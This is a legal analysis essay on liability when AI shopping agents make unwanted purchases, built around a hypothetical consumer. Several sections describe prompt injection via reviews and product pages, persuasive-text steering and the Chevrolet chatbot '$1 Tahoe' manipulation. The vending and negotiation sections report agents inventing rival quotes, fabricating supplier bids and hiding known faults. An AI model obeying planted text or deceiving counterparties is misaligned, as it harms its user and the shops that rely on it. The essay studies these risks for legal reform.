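Mara's instruction, "Washing machine for flat 10, up to £400", was not very careful. A person would understand it, but she could have written "one washing machine". Courts have no simple rule about how such carelessness affects a user's case. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal said that carelessness is relevant to whether equity should help, but does not by itself rule out help. Mance noted that most unilateral mistakes involve some fault, and thought the question was whether Quoine's errors were so bad that it deserved to lose millions of dollars.

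If the shop knew or should have known about the error and has not yet spent anything, Mara's carelessness should matter very little. Cancelling the deal takes away only a profit the shop had no good reason to expect. People also use AI assistants so they can ask for things in ordinary language, and they would lose that benefit if they had to write each request like a purchase contract.

Mara's carelessness matters more once the shop has spent money. If it has delivered ten machines, somebody has to pay to have nine of them collected. It would be reasonable to let Mara return them but make her pay for the collection. Section 10 of UETA similarly requires individuals to take reasonable steps to return the goods. The common-law rule is less flexible, because the contract is either void or fully binding.

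A user who has had a clear chance to correct the error has a much weaker case for escaping the deal. If the assistant had asked "Ten machines for £3,890?" and Mara had tapped yes without reading it, she could hardly say that she didn't expect ten machines. Courts could also expect more of a company that writes instructions for thousands of purchases than of someone buying one washing machine, because the company can first test its instructions on a few hundred imaginary orders.

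### Who can prevent these errors most cheaply?

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Quoine fits that description well. It forgot about the Quoter Program, did not notice for six days and ran an exchange that could sell Bitcoin its customers didn't have. Quoine had to pay, so the majority's result is easier to accept than its reasoning.

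Most of the errors that could leave Mara with ten washing machines would probably be easiest for the assistant's supplier to prevent. It could have the assistant ask before buying more than one of any large appliance, and that single change would protect all its users. The same question would catch a typing error, a misread address or an unwanted plan to resell. The shop is better placed to prevent faults in its own website, and it can also catch other people's errors by sending a short message to any household that orders ten machines. Mara could check every basket herself, but the assistant would save her very little time. If it asked her to confirm everything, she would probably stop reading the questions.

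Desai and Riedl are fairly relaxed about errors like these because nobody in the system benefits from them. In one example, an AI agent tries to buy a book priced at $24 million, and the purchase fails because it exceeds the user's credit limit. Sellers already have ways to handle returns, and they can refuse orders from a supplier's agents if too many end in returns or reversed payments. These protections should catch the most absurd purchases, but they are less reliable for an order of £3,890, which is within many people's credit limits. Returns are also expensive when the goods weigh 70 kilograms each.

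The law of mistake only decides whether the contract between Mara and the shop stands, so it can't make the supplier pay. But it can affect how carefully shops look for errors. If a shop loses a sale only when it actually knew about the mistake, it has a reason not to install software that flags suspicious orders, since every flag is evidence against it. A rule based on what the shop should have known, like the one in article 8, removes most of the advantage of not looking. A shop that chose not to look could still lose the sale and have to collect the ten washing machines.

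## What if the agent was manipulated, or did the manipulating?

Suppose Mara's assistant added the £540 service plan because the shop's page contained an instruction for AI agents to include it with every washing machine. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI agent will read it to make the agent act against its user's instructions. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page together, and has no reliable way to treat only the request as an instruction.

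If the shop wrote the text, it is trying to enforce a purchase it rigged. If a stranger put the text in a customer review, the shop may be as innocent as Mara. Her own assistant may also mislead people, for example by telling the shop about a rival offer that doesn't exist. The law's rules about lies and threats assume that a person heard the lie or gave in to the threat, but Mara probably wasn't watching when her assistant was manipulated.

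### How easy is it to steer a shopping agent?

Manipulating agents was fairly easy with models from 2025. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a working imitation of an online store. They planted text only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could put it, such as in reviews and product details. They paired two browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recorded 3,168 runs under attack. The attacks succeeded in between 42% and 69% of runs, depending on the pairing. They included attempts to cause unwanted purchases, leak personal data and cancel orders, and the agents did not reliably resist any type of attack.

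Attacks aimed at users worked about half the time, usually without disrupting the requested task. Someone like Mara could therefore miss an attack, because the right washing machine would still arrive on the right day and she would have no reason to look for anything else.

Text can manipulate an agent without containing a command. In *AgentLAB* (2026), agents spent close to the minimum when the shop's pages had no persuasive text. When search results and product pages included it, such as a claim that premium goods last longer, the agents chose options two or three times as expensive. One agent paid $49.99 for a shirt when the cheapest it had seen cost $13.71.

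Some models resist manipulation much better than others. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or contractors. Some businesses described themselves with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulator when its description contained planted instructions. Even without manipulation, all the models accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones.

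A signed mandate can be valid even if someone rigged the choice it records. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an attack on a shopping agent that used Google's payment protocol, AP2. A dishonest merchant added text to a product description and so influenced how the agent ranked products, without tampering with any signature or payment system.

### Does lying to a machine count?

If a salesman lies to Mara's brother, who then buys the plan for her, she can normally cancel the contract even though she never heard the lie. The law treats a false statement to an agent as a false statement to the principal. This rule is harder to apply to her AI assistant, which is not a person and may not believe anything.

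An English judge considered a similar problem in *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007). Renault offered discounts to members of an airline pilots' union and their immediate families, and Fleetpro abused the scheme, ordering 217 cars through it in ten months. An employee at a dealer typed the orders into a computer system, and nobody on Renault's side read the claim that each order qualified. The judge found that the employee's was the "last human brain in contact with the claim", in a passage quoted by cyb3rcrim3 (2007), a blog on computer crime. He held that a lie told to a machine can still be deceit. Out-Law's *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports that Renault lost anyway because it had profited from the abuse.

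A later case makes this principle harder to use. In *SKAT v Solo Capital* (2025), the High Court rejected the Danish tax authority's claim that fraud had led it to pay out about £1.4 billion in tax refunds. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) concludes from the case that a business must prove its system was built to rely on particular information being true. A business that can't explain how its system works will struggle to prove this.

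This is a reasonable demand to make of a tax office, which can design its own checks. It would be harsh on Mara, who didn't design her assistant and can't see how it weighs a page's contents. She uses it to compare products using what shops publish, so it relies on shops' statements much as her brother would. For misrepresentation, it should be enough that the text misled the assistant.

Mara would still have to show that the text made a difference. An expert could test this on the saved page. In fraud cases, English judges also readily infer that a lie meant to influence a buyer did so, and the lie doesn't have to be the only reason for the purchase.

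### When the shop planted the text

A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to make a contract. That person can cancel the contract even if the speaker believed the statement. Fraud also requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

Suppose hidden text on the shop's page says that the manufacturer gives no guarantee unless the customer buys the plan, and the shop knows this is false. Mara can cancel the plan and recover her payments. The shop can't defend itself by arguing that she should have chosen an assistant that was harder to deceive. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor agreed to buy into a practice after the seller overstated its income. He could have learned the truth from papers the seller had offered him, but the Court of Appeal still let him out of the deal.

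Planted text is often an instruction, however, and "add the service plan" is neither true nor false. A court could say that text disguised as Mara's instruction falsely implies that it comes from her. A simpler argument is that the shop can't treat the resulting order as Mara's acceptance when it knows that its own text produced the order. The objective test doesn't protect a shop that created the false appearance itself, and for the same reason the shop can't claim that the assistant had apparent authority. Mara should satisfy even the narrow knowledge test that the Singapore majority applied to mistakes by trading programs, because a person at the shop planted the text on purpose.

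Ordinary sales talk is a harder case. Shops have long put a "recommended" label next to expensive extras, and customers who buy because of the label still have to pay. A useful test is whether the shop would be happy for Mara to read the text herself. Shops have honest reasons to publish data such as dimensions and stock levels for software to read, but it is hard to think of an honest reason to show an assistant a sales pitch and hide it from the customer. A shop that replies faster than its competitors because it has noticed that AI agents favour the first proposal has not deceived anyone.

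The case for releasing Mara from the plan is therefore strong if the shop planted the text. She can probably keep the machine if the shop sold it separately from the plan.

### Pressure and poor bargaining

Duress is an illegitimate threat that leaves someone with little practical choice but to agree. Judges used to describe it as coercion of the will, a description that fits software poorly. They now ask whether the threat was illegitimate and whether it caused the contract, and a court can answer both questions even when the threat was made to an AI agent. Suppose the shop has Mara's old machine in for repair and tells her assistant that she won't get it back unless she takes the plan. The threat is to her property, so it shouldn't matter that the assistant, rather than Mara, read the message and gave in.

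Most pressure on shopping agents is much milder. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public competition, includes a scenario in which planted text used urgency and emotional appeals on an agent buying coffee. That isn't duress, because the agent could shop elsewhere, just as a person could. If the shop invents a deadline, Mara should complain about the false statement rather than the pressure.

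The doctrine of undue influence protects people who agree to a bad deal because they trusted someone with influence over them, such as a carer or an adviser. An assistant doesn't have that kind of relationship with a shop, but Mara may have one with her assistant, since she lets it spend her money and rarely checks what it does. If the shop pays the assistant's supplier a secret commission on every plan, the assistant starts to resemble a trusted adviser with a hidden interest. The shop would know about the commission, so it could hardly claim to be an innocent outsider. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords required banks to take precautions when a wife guarantees her husband's business debts, because he may have pressured or misled her. A court could extend that reasoning to a shop that pays for an assistant's recommendation, but that would be a considerable step.

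Unconscionability may fit AI agents better than either of these doctrines. A court can refuse to enforce a bargain if one side took unfair advantage of the other's weakness to obtain harsh terms. English judges do this rarely, and Australian and American judges somewhat more often. They look mainly at the terms and the stronger side's conduct, so the doctrine can apply even if nobody believed a lie. It could help against a seller that tested which assistants fail to add up monthly payments and then designed its plans around that failure.

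But a user shouldn't escape a deal just because her agent bargained badly. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models haggled over real products, including cars and electronics, as both buyers and sellers. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than a strong model did when buying from a strong seller, and earned 7% to 14% less when selling to a strong buyer. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above the listed one. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker models, exceeded its budget nearly 12% of the time.

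These models are old, but Anthropic saw a similar gap between newer ones in its office marketplace. When Opus sold to the smaller Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. A shopper who reveals her budget is still bound by the price she agrees to, and the same should apply if her assistant reveals it. Otherwise sellers would have to find out how capable a customer's software was before they could rely on any deal. A purchase above the budget is different, because the user can argue that the assistant had no authority to make it.

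### When a stranger planted the text

Now suppose a prankster posted the text in a review and nobody at the shop knew about it. Mara may still be able to argue that the assistant had no authority to buy the plan. If that fails, for example because the assistant ordered through her own account, she has to ask a court to release her from a contract with a shop that did nothing dishonest.

In English law, an outsider's lie doesn't normally undo a contract unless the other party knew about it or had reason to. The German civil code has a similar rule. The American *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* protects the victim a little more. The victim can cancel unless the other side, in good faith and with no reason to know of the lie, has given value or materially relied on the deal. The shop has delivered a washing machine but may not have done anything yet under the plan, so Mara might be able to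 cancel the plan in America unless a court counts the promise of future repairs as value. UNCITRAL's optional article 8 also covers interference by outsiders, but it helps her only if the shop should have known that she didn't expect the result.

These rules can be hard on the victim. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow with broken glasses signed a document that she thought gave her house to her nephew. It actually transferred the house to his business associate, who had lied to her about the document and then mortgaged the house to a building society. The House of Lords held that the document was valid, so the building society could enforce its mortgage.

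There are good arguments for making Mara bear the loss. She chose to use an assistant, saves time by using it, and can limit what it may buy. The shop received an order that looked normal and can't inspect her software. If every hidden trick by a stranger could undo a sale, shops might refuse to deal with AI agents or charge extra for the risk. Users would also have less reason to choose assistants that resist manipulation.

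But Mara can't judge very well how resistant an assistant is to manipulation, and Wang and colleagues found that successful attacks on users often leave no obvious sign. The shop can search its own reviews for suspicious text and ask customers to confirm an expensive extra, and it would notice if sales of service plans suddenly doubled. If the plan is cancelled, the shop loses mainly the profit it expected from the coming months, but if the plan is enforced, Mara has to pay £540 for something she never wanted.

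In *Lickbarrow v Mason* (1787), Mr Justice Ashhurst suggested that when a third person's wrongdoing harms one of two innocent people, the loss should fall on the one who made it possible. That doesn't settle this case, because Mara and the shop both made the loss possible. Mara used an assistant that follows strangers' instructions, and the shop published what the stranger wrote.

It seems fairest to decide based on where the text was and what the shop has already done. If the text was on the shop's own page, only the shop could have removed it, so the shop should release Mara from the rest of the plan. If the assistant picked up the text from an unrelated website or from Mara's email, the shop couldn't have prevented the problem, so she should pay for anything it has delivered in good faith and can't easily take back, though she may have a claim against the assistant's supplier. The shop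 should also bear the loss if the "stranger" was a marketer who earned commission from it on service plans, because it isn't entitled to benefit from its own marketer's fraud.

A court could also divide the loss. In *Ingram v Little* (1960), Lord Justice Devlin suggested this for disputes between two innocent victims of a swindler, but a law reform committee rejected the idea as impractical in 1966. Dividing the loss would suit prompt injection fairly well, since both the user and the shop can take precautions. English judges would probably need legislation to do it.

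### A Chevrolet for $1

People can manipulate a seller's agent too. In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, discovered that its sales chatbot ran on ChatGPT and would talk about almost anything. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* describes how one visitor got it to write computer code. Another offered it $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which normally sold for more than $50,000. The chatbot answered, "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies."

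A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for $1 after a user told it to agree with customers and to use a phrase the user supplied. AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet Dealer Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1* attributes the answer to the user's manipulation. The evidence for the exchange is a set of screenshots. When The Autopian tried the chatbot about a day later, the chatbot refused to discuss anything unrelated to cars. The dealer did not honour the offer, and nobody appears to have sued.

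The dealer couldn't have escaped by arguing, as Air Canada tried to, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. But attributing the words to the dealer doesn't make them a promise. The objective test doesn't help this user, because he knew he had dictated the answer. In *Leonard v PepsiCo* (1999), a federal judge in New York similarly rejected a claim to a fighter jet shown as a joke in a television advert for Pepsi's loyalty points, because no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously.

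The absurd price makes the Chevrolet case easy, but it isn't essential. If the user had used the same trick to get a plausible discount of 10%, he would still have known that the dealer hadn't agreed to it. But if the chatbot had offered 10% off to a customer who just asked about the price, that customer would have had no reason to doubt it. Jake Moffatt was in that position when he asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares.

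Suppose Mara's AI assistant manipulates the shop's sales agent into selling her the washing machine for £1 while she is asleep. She has done nothing dishonest, but she shouldn't be able to enforce the price. If her brother had tricked a shop assistant into giving her the same deal, she couldn't have enforced it either, even if she hadn't known about the trick.

### When the user's own agent lies

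AI agents sometimes lie to get a better deal without being told to. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5, running a simulated vending machine business, falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics, so a user can't assume that a new model will be as honest as the one it replaces. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record on the same test while fabricating bids from suppliers.

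Agents may also hide things. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) reports that a monitoring system flagged between 83 and 179 deceptive acts per 100 negotiations between language models. Every model that acted as a seller concealed a known transmission fault when it threatened the deal. The negotiations were simulated, so no real customer lost money, but courts have long experience with lies of this kind.

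Suppose Mara's assistant falsely tells the shop that a competitor has quoted £349 for the same machine, and the shop cuts its price from £389 to match. Mara didn't ask the assistant to lie and doesn't know that it did.

Not every false statement in a negotiation has legal consequences. If the assistant had said that Mara couldn't go above £350, most people would have treated it as a normal bluff. An invented rival offer is different because it is a false claim that something happened. In *Kabatchnick v Hanover-Elm* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a tenant could sue a landlord who had invented a rival offer of $10,000 a year to get a higher rent.

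Under the general English rule, a seller doesn't have to volunteer a fault, though a half-truth can be a misrepresentation, and businesses must disclose more to consumers. A private seller's agent that doesn't mention a faulty transmission may therefore cause its user no legal trouble, but one that writes "no known problems" probably will.

Mara can lose her discount even though she didn't know the assistant's claim was false. If the claim counts as hers, the shop can cancel the sale even if she was honest. But she has probably used the machine by then, so the shop would rather have its £40. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, someone whose false statement led to a contract has to pay damages unless they prove they reasonably believed it. Mara never thought about the competitor's price, so she can hardly prove she believed what the assistant said about it. Parliament didn't have AI agents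 in mind, but the result seems sensible, because Mara would only be giving back money she got through a lie.

A claim for fraud would be much harder. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended someone to believe it and either intended the AI to produce it or was reckless about its truth. Mara didn't intend the lie, or intend the shop to believe it. The legal statement doesn't bind courts, and Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it leaves out questions about how AI forms contracts.

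A business that employs a human negotiator, by contrast, can be vicariously liable for the negotiator's fraud, meaning that it answers for a wrong someone else committed. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith* (1912), a law firm had to compensate a client whom its clerk had defrauded, although the firm knew nothing about the fraud and gained nothing from it. Whittaker explains that vicarious liability can't apply to an AI system, because the system isn't a person who can commit a wrong. A company that replaces its negotiators with software may therefore become harder to sue for fraud.

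Liability for carelessness can partly fill that gap. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce thinks that a person who presents a chatbot as speaking for them may be liable for negligent misrepresentation, and that courts should look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed it. Someone who only passes on AI output, without claiming to know whether it is true, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. That exception shouldn't help Mara much, even if her assistant identified itself as an AI, because she sent it to bargain with the shop, which had to act on what it said.

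Even without knowing about a lie, a user could also count as dishonest if she was reckless. If Mara tells her assistant to say whatever gets the lowest price, she doesn't care whether its statements are true. A company that runs thousands of negotiations and sees invented quotes in its own logs can't keep claiming that it didn't expect them. And if Mara reads the messages before the shop confirms the order, notices the false quote and says nothing, she has adopted the lie.

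Suppliers may lose money by making their agents honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to get better bargaining results made it a stronger but less honest negotiator. Users have less reason to want such an agent if they must give back whatever they gain from its lies. But the shop has to discover the lie first, and few shops will check whether a competitor really quoted £349 for a washing machine.

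## Should consumers be bound less tightly than businesses, and who then pays?

A company that uses an AI agent for its purchasing can test it, read its logs every week, negotiate with the supplier over who pays for mistakes, and insure against some of the remaining losses. Mara can do almost none of this. She buys a washing machine perhaps once in ten years, so she can't find out how often her assistant adds things users didn't ask for. A company that places thousands of orders can also treat an unwanted £540 plan as a cost of doing business, while Mara may miss the money.

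These differences are a good reason to bind consumers less tightly. Legislators have long protected consumers for similar reasons, but EU consumer law assumes that a human makes the purchasing decision, as Busch points out in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026). It restricts dark patterns, which are page designs that manipulate people, but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. Other protections, such as disclosure rules, may matter less than they used to, because legislators designed them around the limits of human attention and an assistant can read forty pages of terms in seconds. Mara may be better informed with an assistant than without one, as long as it tells her what it found.

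Sellers would bear the cost of a softer rule, at least at first. A shop sees an order and an address but not the user's instruction to the agent, so it can't tell a careful user from a careless one, and it may not know whether the buyer is a household or a small business. If one agent order in twenty comes back and each return costs the shop £60, the shop has to add about £3 to the price of every machine, including those bought by customers who check their own baskets. Some shops may prefer to block agents altogether. Freshfields reports that the European Commission's review of consumer law, the Fitness Check, raised this concern, noting that users might challenge contracts that went beyond what they had consented to.

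That cost depends on how easily consumers can get out of a purchase. A right to return anything an agent bought, at any time, would be expensive. Releasing consumers only from purchases that no sensible user would expect should cost much less.

The line between consumers and businesses is also rather crude. A dentist with a two-chair practice can't test an AI agent any better than Mara can. UK payment law gives businesses with fewer than ten staff and a modest turnover much the same protection as consumers, and rules on AI agents could do the same.

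### Cancelling within 14 days

Consumers in the EU and the UK can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days "for any reason without justification", in the words of the *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations. The right should apply whether Mara or her assistant placed the order, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone made a mistake. The dentist doesn't have this right when buying for the practice. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases.

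The 14 days start on delivery for goods, such as the washing machine, but when the contract is made for services, such as the service plan. If the machine takes ten days to arrive, Mara may have only four days left to cancel the plan when she finds the paperwork in the box. If she asked for cover to begin immediately, she may owe for the days she had it, about £5 for ten days.

She could also get out of the plan by returning the machine within its own 14 days, because cancelling a main purchase normally ends any linked contract too. But she would lose the machine she wanted, and would probably have to pay to return it, just to get rid of a plan she didn't want.

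If the seller didn't tell the consumer about the right to cancel, the time limit is extended by up to twelve months. It is not clear whether a shop has told Mara about this right if only her assistant read the message. Sending the notice to her own email address is safer for the shop and fairer to her.

The right to cancel doesn't cover many of the things people are likely to delegate, such as booking hotel rooms, car hire or event tickets for a particular date, or buying perishable food or goods made to order. A consumer can also lose the right by agreeing to an immediate download. So Mara can cancel if her assistant buys ten washing machines, but she may not be able to if it books a hotel for the wrong weekend.

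William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day (Part 1)* lists an online "withdrawal button" among the EU's changes for 2026. An assistant could press the button for its user, but someone still has to notice the unwanted purchase in time.

Some narrower rules fit the service plan better. In both the EU and the UK, a seller needs the consumer's express consent to charges on top of the main price, and a box that the shop has ticked in advance doesn't count as consent. If Mara's assistant left such a box ticked, she should be able to recover the payments. A 2005 order also gives British consumers 45 days to cancel an extended warranty on household electrical goods if it lasts more than a year, and lets them end it later for a proportionate refund. If the order covers Mara's plan, she can cancel it on those terms.

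EU law requires online sellers to have consumers explicitly acknowledge that an order creates an obligation to pay, which is why many order buttons include the word "pay". If the seller's website doesn't do this, the contract doesn't bind the consumer. According to Busch, it is unresolved whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for its user. If it can't, consumers could get out of almost any purchase an agent made without asking them, not just service plans. A court would probably try to avoid that result, since it would let Mara refuse to pay even for the machine she asked for.

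### Card and bank refunds

People who lose money to card fraud usually get most of it back. Someone whose card is stolen loses at most £35 in the UK and €50 in the EU, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In the United States the limit is $50 for credit cards. For debit cards it is generally $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of learning about it, and $500 if they take longer. Debit card customers who don't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of receiving a statement can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

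Mara's monthly £15 probably doesn't qualify, because these rules cover *unauthorised* payments. In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way they agreed with the bank. Mara connected her card to the assistant and passed the bank's security checks. The bank will say this was her consent, and it never saw the instruction about £400.

American law leads to much the same result. Under the official commentary to the debit-card rules, if you give someone your card and they spend more than you allowed, you are fully liable until you tell the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the credit-card rules, liability depends on whether the person who made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. Software is not a person, so neither rule fits Mara's assistant exactly. But if the assistant is only a tool, Mara made the payment herself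 and is no better off.

A signed mandate could change the answer. If Mara had signed one with a total budget of £400, and her bank had agreed to accept only payments within that budget, she could argue that she never consented to the first instalment. If the bank had made no such promise, any dispute over the budget would be between Mara and her assistant's supplier.

Two other refund rights don't fit her case either. EU and UK customers have eight weeks to reclaim certain payments that a seller initiated, if they could not reasonably have expected the amount and had not approved the exact figure in advance. That would help if the shop had raised the price from £15 to £45. A British credit card company can also be liable alongside the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100. That would help if the shop had lied about the plan, but not if the assistant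 misunderstood its user, because then the shop has done nothing wrong for which the card company could share liability.

Mara can at least tell her bank to stop the monthly payments. But if the plan was binding, it continues, and the shop can still sue her for the remaining instalments.

Even when a bank refunds a customer, it may not bear the loss. Card networks let banks reverse many payments through chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop.

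### The European Law Institute's model rules

In April 2025 the European Law Institute (ELI) adopted model rules that would release some consumers more directly. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) describes 25 articles on how suppliers should design digital assistants, the contracts involved, and suppliers' liability to third parties. The rules have no legal force of their own, but the drafters hope legislators will use them.

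The rules separate "Contract I", under which a supplier provides Mara's assistant, from "Contract II", which the assistant makes between Mara and the shop. The distinction is useful because her problem may lie in only one of them. If a court holds her to the plan, she can still complain to the supplier that the assistant did its job badly. If the court releases her, she has lost little and has much less to claim from the supplier, but the shop has a loss.

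Most of the articles that the European Law Institute (ELI) discussed in a webinar that June concern the supplier. Article 6 requires suppliers to use a confirmation model or an objection model, or to allow consumers to opt out entirely, according to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Under a confirmation model, the assistant would buy the plan only after Mara said yes. Under an objection model, it would tell her about the plan and buy it unless she said no. An objection model is more convenient but works badly for someone who doesn't check her phone all weekend.

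Article 12 covers conflicts of interest, such as when the supplier earns a commission from a shop that its assistant recommends. Under article 15, a supplier that learns of a problematic seller has to warn its users. The supplier usually knows more about such sellers than any of its customers do. One unwanted service plan looks like an accident to Mara, but the supplier may have received 300 complaints about the same shop.

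Whether Mara is bound depends mostly on Article 22, which limits the attribution of an assistant's acts to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Mara could reasonably have expected her assistant to choose a mediocre machine or miss a £10 discount, but not to spend more on a service plan than on the machine itself, so she has a good argument that she isn't bound by the plan.

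The test described in ELI's summary depends on how the assistant behaved, but UNCITRAL's optional article 8 releases a user only if the other side also knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect the result. This difference matters to an honest shop that received a normal order.

Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, raised this problem at the webinar, out of concern for fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also questioned whether treating an assistant as a tool differed from agency theory, since the rules have "agent-like" features. Tang seems to be right. If a drill malfunctions, we don't usually ask whether the owner expected it before deciding who was using it. Article 22 works more like a limit on an agent's authority, but a shop that deals with a human agent can often rely on apparent authority. A legislature that adopts such a limit should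 probably also give shops some of that protection.

Tang also thought that some of the liability provisions might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads a unit in the European Commission's justice department, praised the rules for making AI-enabled contracts more certain, but warned that some of the suppliers' obligations were too rigid.

The rules partly address both objections. ELI scaled businesses' obligations to their size, which should help a small company that supplies an assistant. The chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties could also let a shop claim against the supplier when a consumer gets out of a purchase. At the webinar, Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, defended the emphasis on transparency, accountability and consumer safeguards, and the discussion turned to insurance and to suppliers as the "best risk avoiders". That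 reasoning supports making suppliers pay for malfunctions, but not making an innocent shop pay first and then seek the money from the supplier.

Sørensen was also open to turning the rules into contract terms. According to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, the European Law Institute's project with UNCITRAL will cover both consumer and business-to-business transactions, and runs until March 2027. Model terms could be quicker than legislation, but suppliers would be free to ignore them.

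### What regulators did in 2026

Under the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set, or none, and they could change their minds at any time. Legal 500 gives a maximum price as an example of a criterion. A supplier would have to apply that limit to the total cost. If Mara asked to confirm anything over £400, neither the £389 machine nor a £15 instalment would trigger a request on its own, although the plan alone costs £540.

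The proposal is much stricter about conflicts of interest. If the assistant's supplier receives any payment for proposing a contract, the assistant must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has turned confirmation off. So an assistant whose supplier earned commission on service plans could not buy one without asking. Legal 500 points out that this favors agents funded by subscriptions over those funded by commissions, because only subscription-funded agents could buy without asking. That disadvantage for commission-funded agents seems reasonable, since a user who turns off confirmation is trusting the assistant to choose in her interest.

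Another provision, article 27, would reduce the information that businesses must provide when both sides of a deal are automated. This makes some sense, because an AI agent doesn't need large print. But Mara still needs to know that £15 a month comes to £540, and she may have to rely on her assistant alone to tell her.

The act would also tighten the rules on free trials. A paid subscription could begin only if the consumer expressly confirmed it at the end of the trial, as Busch explains in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026). The rule would cover a service plan with a free first month but not one whose first month cost €1, and Busch calls on legislators to close that gap.

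A supplier that broke the rules on agents would automatically commit an unfair commercial practice, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Consumers don't receive the fines, but existing EU law gives victims of unfair practices remedies such as compensation. That could let someone like Mara recover the cost of the plan from a supplier that hid its commission. The rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force, and they would not protect consumers in the UK, where Mara lives.

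In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that a business answers for its AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or provided the agent. Businesses that breach consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, according to Pinsent Masons.

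This helps Mara if the shop's own AI sales agent misled her about the plan, because the shop can't blame the company that built the agent. But the CMA wrote the guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers, not for customers who send their own agents shopping. The supplier of Mara's assistant is also a business dealing with a consumer, so it should not let the assistant mislead her about what it has bought. This doesn't settle whether she owes the shop £15 a month.

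Busch thinks legislators should soon settle how consumers, suppliers and sellers divide the cost of a wrong purchase. Existing rules give little guidance on this, and Busch argues that waiting too long is now a greater risk than acting too early. The conclusion is notable because Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared, although Busch alone is responsible for its contents.

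### What suppliers promise their users

If Mara has to pay for the plan, she can try to claim the money back from the agent's supplier, but suppliers' standard terms tend to make this difficult. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 made users responsible for what its services did on their behalf, and set a similar limit based on six months' fees. Someone who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 under OpenAI's terms and $120 under Anthropic's, far less than the price of a £540 service plan.

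American courts often enforce such limits. In the UK, a company that provides a paid service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill and can't simply exclude that duty in its terms. A court can also refuse to enforce an unfair limit on liability. Mara would argue that a careful supplier would not let an assistant with a £400 budget take on a three-year commitment without asking. The argument is strong, but she would have to make it in court against a company that knows far more about the assistant than she does.

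New European rules on defective products will do little to help consumers whose AI assistants make unwanted purchases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must implement by December 2026, covers software and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. A court may presume a defect if the producer withholds technical evidence. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not money wasted on an unwanted purchase. Mara would have a better claim if the assistant had damaged her property than she has over the plan. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for AI.

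### Who ends up paying the £540?

Suppose Mara notices the plan after three months. She has paid £45 and has £495 left to pay. Nobody lied to her or tampered with her assistant, she hasn't called out an engineer, and the special British rules on warranties and ticked boxes don't apply.

| Rule | What happens to Mara | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Plan binds her, and she has no claim | Pays £540 | Nobody |
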